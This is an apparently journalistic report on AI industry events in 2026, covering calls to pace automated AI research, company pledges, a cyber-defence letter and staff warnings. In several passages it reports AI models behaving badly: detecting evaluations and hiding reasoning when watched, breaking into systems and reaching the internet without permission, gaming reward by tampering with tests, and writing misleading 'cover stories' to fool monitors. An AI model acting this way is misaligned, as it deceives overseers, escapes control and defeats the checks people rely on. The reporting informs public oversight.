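A limit on the largest training runs is comparatively easy to check, because they use enormous amounts of computing power for weeks or months. Automated research is harder to detect because it can consist of thousands of smaller experiments, run in the same data centres used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to find out how much of a company's computing power went to improving new models, without learning trade secrets that a rival or a foreign government could use.

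The experts would also have to agree on when a slowdown should begin. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds that mark when automated AI research is likely to become severely dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would be much gentler than a general halt, but someone would have to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, even though the same experiment can be both.

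Inspectors could not rely on tests of the models alone. Rodriguez reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, the model detected that it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently elsewhere, so inspectors would also need access to a company's records and staff.

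Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signer, wanted to start with more openness inside the United States about training, internal use and safeguards. This order seems sensible because American officials would need the same information to enforce an international agreement, and it would be useful even without one. Fist and colleagues also recommend work on transparency and on verification between parties that do not trust each other. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, and warn that new regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

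Some signers shared these doubts. In comments reported by The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred an advance plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. But Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A lawmaker can tell from the list of signers that they all want the option of slowing down, but can learn very little from it about when they would use that option.

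### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and 1,224 a day later. Willison gives 1,324, and the total eventually reached 1,386. The organisers checked signers' work addresses, so the statement avoided the prank signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in 2023.

Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and thezvi published the result: 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn gives only a rough count of staff, but the differences are too large for that to explain. thezvi also noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

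These percentages understate the support among senior staff. akrolsmir's copy of the list begins with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, followed by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei is the only chief executive of a major laboratory among the leaders at the top of the list. At least five signers gave their job as pretraining at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so they were asking for the means to slow down their own work. Other signers were recruiters, salespeople or content producers, whose signatures are some evidence of the mood in a company but little evidence about the technology.

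Several signers had been warning about AI for years. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton had signed the 2023 pause letter while at DeepMind, and Neel Nanda had signed "A Right to Warn". Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest that September, also signed. The statement was fairly cautious by their standards, and they signed it alongside colleagues who had never signed anything like it.

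Employees of rival companies had acted together once before that year. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI backed the bans in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". As the title suggests, they did not want the Pentagon to play the companies off against one another. OpenAI and Google both later accepted broader military use anyway. Unlike the February signers, who wanted their companies to refuse a powerful customer, the July signers asked for something that OpenAI and Anthropic were happy to support.

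### An employee letter that employers helped to write

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Encode had earlier co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI opposed, but OpenAI supported the statement. The day after publication, Altman told reporters in Washington that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

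OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the finished text without committing to slow down. OpenAI said that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic stressed that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and that research it published in June pointed to the same need.

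This makes it hard to treat the statement as an employee letter like the earlier ones. In the 2024 letter on SB 1047, the most informative signatures came from people who contradicted their own managers. An OpenAI employee who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with a text that her company had helped to write, so her signature was much less informative and probably carried little risk for her. The executives who signed could also change their companies' plans themselves, but they asked somebody else to act. "Industry statement" would be a more accurate name, at least for these two companies.

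The name fits Meta's signers less well. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Days earlier, Meta had also backed a letter in favour of open models, which no government can easily slow down once they are public. The dozens of Meta employees who signed were therefore disagreeing with their company's public position, and their signatures may deserve more attention than the much larger number from Anthropic.

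OpenAI, one of the companies to be paced, helped draft the statement, which may also help explain why the signers asked nothing of the companies. This does not prove that OpenAI weakened the text, because the organisers themselves wanted a mild demand that would attract as many senior signers as possible. Its involvement also has an advantage, because a company that has publicly endorsed the need for pacing tools will find it awkward to oppose them later. A letter written entirely by its staff could not have had that effect.

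### From an option to a slowdown

The Next Web reported that Congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, connected the new statement with a proposed bill on an AI "kill switch", an early use of the text by a politician. On 3 September, the sponsors of the three state AI laws asked for a slowdown. They called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and for initiatives to "pace the frontier", according to the text on the New York State Assembly's site. The phrase probably came from the July statement, though the sponsors did not cite its signers. They did cite the recent incidents, in which the agents' behaviour had made a slowdown seem more urgent.

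Some signers had meanwhile become more worried. In July, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked only for tools that the world might need one day. In a later blog post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

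On 12 September, Amodei went beyond asking for the option to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons as AI's growing ability to build better AI and the Hugging Face incident. The July statement he had signed was not one of them, although its signers had also worried about AI building better AI, and his title repeats theirs almost word for word.

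He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give independent evaluators continuing access, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
- The United States and other democracies would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they could, while recognising how hard it would be to verify.

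Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and promised the evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there in recent weeks. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Musk said Amodei was right. These pledges fit what the July signers wanted, because embedded evaluators could check whether a company was slowing down. The pledges are a change in company policy, but neither Amodei nor Altman is known to have credited the statement for them.

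In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about commercial competition but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit Anthropic. This does not make Amodei insincere, but it is a good reason to have independent evaluators and to publish their findings.

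### The White House and China

The July signers had addressed the US government, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said after Amodei's essay that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Both governments were treating a slowdown as a concession to the other. The signers had described this problem when they wrote that countries are also under pressure not to slow down alone.

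Even so, the White House took two steps that came closer to the signers' request. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments can use the dialogue to discuss verification, but they did not agree to build pacing tools or limit any training.

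Four days later Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could help verify a slowdown, but the companies did not promise to slow down. Neither step amounts to the international effort the statement's signers had in mind, and no official is known to have credited them. The summer's incidents and the state of relations with China explain both steps at least as well as the statement does.

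### The announcements of 30 November

OpenAI was the first to slow down some of its own work. It paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, and in September it stopped training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. The incidents clearly prompted both decisions, and the statement played no part in them.

Anthropic's decision is harder to explain. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. According to ABC News, he said that no specific security incident or concern had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But in his September essay he had given the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to slow down, so it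 may still have influenced him.

Amodei also said he had not joined the campaign for a pause. ABC News quoted him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases this belief on the view that the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do and are not a fixed probability of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that careful work can make the risks very small. The reply seems fair, since Amodei had warned in September that AI might progress too fast for the people trying to understand it to keep up.

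Under Amodei's second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei called this an experiment and a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait addresses the July signers' main worry more directly than the six-week delay, because it slows the loop in which one model helps to build the next.

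The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin. It also said that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a 26 October investor document. If so, Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it. The post accepted that the delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors is legally risky, but the company alone decides when it ends. Anthropic was also still releasing new models that autumn, and its share price rose on the day of the announcement.

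Amodei wanted Congress to go much further than his own company had. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, independent tests, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Officials could block a model they judged unsafe. Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, at least among American companies. But Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump could veto it.

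Amodei's essay also suggests how staff opinions can influence a company without a letter. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies then often become more interested in the same practice. If enough researchers care about pacing, laboratories may adopt it to attract them, and every laboratory could see from the July list how many of its rivals' senior staff did care. The statement could plausibly have had influence this way, though nobody has shown that it affected the autumn's decisions.

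Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal hours after Amodei's. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds, and promised to publish its own results.

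A common measure would be useful, because companies cannot agree to stop at a limit that each measures differently. Perplexity may not be good enough for this. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

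The proposals of the autumn differ most in who would do the checking:

| Measure | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What happens to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company | Independent evaluators | No known penalty |
| White House accord | The White House and six companies | External auditors | Nothing a court can enforce |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Possibly its embedded evaluators | No known penalty |
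| Amodei's proposed law | Congress | Government agencies or testers they license | Officials could block the model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on intelligence | Agreement among laboratories | Not specified | Not specified |

Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt it competitively. The July signers had described nearly the same problem. But OpenAI had helped word their statement, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the signers persuaded its leaders, who seem to have held this view already.

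## The August 2026 letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 27 August 2026, a month after "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI published another open letter, this one signed by more than 100 organisations instead of individuals. They warned that attackers would soon use AI far more widely and skilfully, and that defenders had limited time to repair their systems first. The signers wanted hospitals, water utilities and other essential services to get money, training and AI models that could help protect them. They did not ask anyone to slow AI development. A week later OpenAI promised $1 billion of help. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have published how many hospitals or water utilities were using their models.

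### Who signed and what they asked for

OpenAI's early list of signers has nearly 130 names, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the security firm CrowdStrike, Visa, Mastercard and several banks. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, also signed, as Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* pointed out. Meta is not on the list. Neither is any hospital, water utility or electricity company, although the signers were most worried about such services. Lawmakers can see from the list that large technology and finance companies agreed with the letter, but not whether the people who run water utilities thought its remedy would help them.

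The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has separate requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and set higher standards for the software it buys or builds, including code that AI writes.
- Security firms and their technology partners should keep testing their defences against the most capable models, help infrastructure operators install AI tools, and share what they learn about attacks.
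- Governments should coordinate defence, share intelligence, pay for protection where essential services lack staff or money, speed up programmes that give trusted defenders access to restricted models, and "impose costs on attackers".
- Frontier AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help, and make sure that AI agents can be traced.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) also lists a request that AI companies give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's site does not state this request explicitly.

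The AI company staff who supported SB 1047 in 2024 also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, but they wanted a law with penalties. The August signers named no sums, deadlines or penalties. They suggested that security firms measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work, but set no targets. "Significant funding" could mean a million dollars or a billion, so it would be hard to show later that a signer had fallen short.

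### How long defenders have

The signers' central claim depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the hacking abilities of their strongest models and can ban users who misuse them. Nobody can enforce these limits on an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. Suppose a closed model can find a flaw in a water company's pump software in August, and an open model can find it in January. The company has five months to find and repair the flaw before many more attackers can exploit it.

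The best public measurement of this delay comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest normally needed at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

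AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack begins once the attacker has some access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

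These networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that a model could get as far inside a well-protected company. AISI also treats the network comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. But it did little to optimise the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the attacks. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so an attacker with a small budget could afford many failed attempts.

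The leading models were improving quickly as well. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level tasks in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. If open models took four to seven months to match those two, they would catch up between August and November 2026, so the signers' window could end as early as the month they wrote.

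AISI warned against using its results to make this prediction, and it was right to be careful. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The signers' estimate of "coming months" was fair for ordinary attacks but may have been too pessimistic for the most difficult ones.

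On 18 August, three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare for attacks on Siemens industrial controllers, and named water utilities among the sectors at risk. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said AI can cause serious problems without inventing new techniques, because it makes old weaknesses much more dangerous. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had made a similar forecast in June, warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

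The delay is useful only if defenders can repair their systems in that time. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial and internet-connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that the pace of repair in critical infrastructure was "glacial". Operators have to negotiate a time to stop the machinery, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. In November the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group led by chief executives, also warned that upgrades can interrupt the services they are meant to protect, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. A utility that can stop its pumps only once a year may not be able to make the repair within five months.

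### What the attack figures count

The figures in the reporting on the letter measure quite different things, and none counts AI-enabled attacks the same way for both 2025 and 2026. The two figures for October come second-hand from *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion article in Mint by two Yale law students.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
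| September 2025 | About 30 | Targets that a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to enter with Anthropic's coding tool; it allegedly breached several | Fox Business |
| 2025 | Nearly 6,000 | Cyber incidents of any kind that Ukraine's national response team handled | OpenAI |
| January to June 2026 | 88 per cent | Share of newly published demonstration exploits that attackers took up within 48 hours, according to CrowdStrike | SiliconANGLE |
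| October 2026 | More than 2,250 | Microsoft systems that a Chinese state-linked group using AI tried to breach, in a campaign against hundreds of organisations | Mint |
| October 2026 | At least 600 | Businesses and infrastructure operators whose systems one criminal gang locked, with no stated use of AI | Mint |

The rise from about 30 targets in one AI-assisted campaign to hundreds in another fits the signers' prediction, but two campaigns are too few to establish a rate, and Anthropic and Microsoft may define a target differently. CrowdStrike's figure shows that defenders have very little time once someone publishes a working exploit, but without the same figure for 2025, there is no way to tell from it whether AI has shortened that time.

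Security researchers also found more vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, in September 2026 than in any earlier month, according to Mint. This may mean that defenders are looking harder. In October OpenAI announced that its model had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The US National Security Agency told businesses to fix them immediately or take their sites offline, and Britain, Canada and at least seven other countries took government websites down as a precaution. The discovery helped defenders in the long run, but it also forced them to make emergency repairs.

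### What the companies delivered by December

On 3 September, OpenAI responded to some of the complaints that the letter gave no sums of money. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support, which it aimed for defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to water, electricity, local government and smaller banks. OpenAI also announced a trial with an information-sharing centre for state and local governments. The centre's members include public hospitals, but the trial's first participants were to come from the public sector and water systems.

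Much of this money is a discount on a product whose price OpenAI sets, so the programme may cost the company far less than $1 billion. Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. Utilities that together serve more than half of the US population attended a meeting that week, but attendance alone does not make a power grid secure. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) said that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems.

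The announcement of this change in company conduct refers to the previous week's letter, but the letter was more likely part of the same campaign than the reason for the money. OpenAI published both, and it had presumably begun planning such a large programme before 27 August.

At the start of December, OpenAI and AWS added up to $25 million in credits, valid until 31 March 2027. Each eligible organisation would receive $50,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*, so the full $25 million would cover 500 organisations.

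The evidence of results is better in Europe, though it also comes from the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency used its models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that all four were then fixed. Poland's response team found six in a widely used router system, and the manufacturer repaired them. In a wider review with several companies' models, the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine. That is a good result for expert teams, but a small hospital with one IT technician might struggle to repeat it.

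Anthropic had started earlier. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* reports that the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing in April and added power, water and healthcare organisations in June. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic also offered $15 million in credits to state, local and tribal governments in June. Six days before the letter, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security and said it would soon let more defenders use its strongest models.

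Anthropic opened its most powerful models to more security teams on 6 October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access. Infrastructure operators can apply for the first. Only a small group that Anthropic vets with the US government can use the least restricted level, to test systems such as power grids. Two days later the company announced on-site engineers for infrastructure operators and free scans for open-source projects. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that on 30 November it opened a newer model to US public-sector security teams that pass its checks. These steps match what the letter's signers wanted from AI companies, but the letter did not prompt the October expansion, which Anthropic had already announced in August.

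Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but that figure doesn't show how many were repaired. In its October announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although finding flaws was easier than ever.

Defenders can also lose access to AI help during an attack. In October attackers targeted OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, continuously for 48 hours. Its staff used leading AI models to defend it until safety filters stopped the models from helping. According to Mint, OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack and happened to be admitted during it. A company that had not applied would have had to wait for approval while its attackers used open models without filters.

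### What governments did

The signers asked governments to pay for cyber defence, but the United States had been cutting its own cyber defences. Crellin reports that the Trump administration reduced the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by about a third in 2025. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration wanted further cuts and that its nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for Senate confirmation. The signers did not mention the cuts, perhaps because many of them sell to the US government. The administration is not known to have reversed the cuts since the letter.

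European governments used the companies' access programmes more visibly. By November, NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland had access to OpenAI's models, and Ukraine was using them to protect civilian infrastructure. None of them is known to have credited the letter.

The Yale students proposed an emergency line for cases like OpenCode's. A victim would contact the government, which would confirm who was calling and arrange monitored access to unrestricted models for perhaps 72 hours. CISA could check many callers quickly, because nearly 7,800 infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. The proposal is more precise than anything the August signers asked of governments, and a legislator could turn it into a bill fairly easily.

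On 2 December the US cybersecurity agency warned that the most advanced models could break encryption that protects communications and other digital infrastructure, according to Qubit's *Veszélybe kerülhet az internet biztonsága, a techcégek közös nyilatkozatban ígérik annak megerősítését* (2026). Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised to help customers move to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. All except Apple were on the early list of signers of the August letter. Qubit noted that neither the agency nor the companies had explained in detail how they would do this.

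### The signers' commercial interest

Gallagher accepted the technical case for the letter but distrusted its timing. He told SiliconANGLE that a developer that releases more capable models while warning of imminent disaster looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Most of the security vendors on the list already sold AI products, and OpenAI's main offer to utilities was access to its own models. A water company that builds its defences around free credits may have to start paying when they run out. Gallagher also has a commercial interest, because his firm sells security.

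In April, OpenAI had argued that such cyber abilities would probably spread beyond a few groups, and that if attackers will get them anyway, withholding them from defenders only makes matters worse. Anthropic was more concerned that its own models might help attackers. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that many customers receive only a finished product, such as a suggested repair, and cannot give the model instructions directly. This makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a customer and misuse the model.

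Tests by AISI, which has no security product to sell, support OpenAI's answer. But OpenAI takes for granted that a stronger model will follow. If open models keep trailing the leading closed ones by several months, defenders will have only that long to prepare after each new closed model. OpenAI released Astra on the day it announced the $1 billion programme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI and Anthropic employees had asked for a way to slow releases of more capable models, but the August signers left out that option.

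Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the money to utilities and hospitals directly. Each could then choose its own supplier, or hire an engineer to make the repairs if it lacked staff.

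## Resignations, staff warnings and the response of Congress in autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, eleven days after the letter on cyberattacks, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Speaking only for himself, he was much blunter than the July statement, which had used wording that more than a thousand people could accept. Over the next three months, other insiders and outside critics also made sharper accusations than the July signers had. Members of Congress responded with an investigation, several letters and calls for a new committee, but no federal law on frontier AI had followed by early December.

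### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

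Other researchers, mostly at OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings before. Coxon's case was unusual because two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, the head of its Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers' methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

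Outsiders can check some of these claims. Marks wrote that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents. Coxon's description of a race also has some support. The day after his post, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell what most of its staff have absorbed, and only a survey of employees could confirm Marks's claim about seniority.

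Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so it is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests. His remark about the missing plan is more useful to legislators than the percentage, because they can ask Anthropic for the plan, but nobody can verify a probability of extinction.

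Nolan also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, including the July statement. She cited no company source for that explanation, and the companies used the pauses to investigate the incidents.

Researchers also continued to publish joint texts. On 28 September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in a paper more easily than the impressions in a resignation post, and they can compare any forecast with what happens later. But they still depend on the companies for data about how much research AI already does.

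### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most hostile joint text of the autumn, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came from people outside the laboratories. It appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names the Center for AI Safety as the organiser. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the non-profit joined a coalition, although the contact addresses on the statement's website are the Center's. Dario Amodei, whose company the Center was now attacking, had signed its 2023 sentence on extinction.

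The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. They say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to gain power.

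The website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists about 90 signers, and The National counted at least 80. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, signed alongside three leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. Neither Hinton nor Bengio is on the list, and nobody on it gives Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a current employer. A few signers, including Igor Babuschkin, have their own AI businesses. Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

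The signers had little inside access, so they relied mostly on public information. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions. Max Tegmark, who also signed, complained in The National that the company boasted "in private" of using AI to speed up AI development, but the filing was public.

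The charge about safety pledges also holds up. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change is important, although the signers' word "quietly" is harder to defend because anyone can compare the two versions.

The lobbying charge is harder to judge. According to Mint, the Center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. In California, Anthropic did press for a softer SB 1047, but it ended up mildly in favour of it and endorsed SB 53 the following year. The public record shows what Anthropic asked for, but not whether it wanted those changes to help its business, to improve the law, or both.

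The signers made no request of Congress. Tegmark urged people to think twice before investing, but there is little sign that many did. Mint reported a share sale of $81.3 billion, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November. A wider sell-off of AI shares probably explains that fall better than the statement.

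### Unnamed staff and unreleased models

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that some of these models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests.

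The sources blamed two technical problems. One comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding model that earns points when its program passes a set of tests can either fix the program or tamper with the tests. If the scoring system can't tell the difference, training rewards the cheating too. More capable models find more of these shortcuts, including some that get round safety rules.

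The second problem could make such cheating harder for researchers to catch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of rule-breaking. The sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Monitors relying on that text could approve a dangerous action.

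The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, or to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

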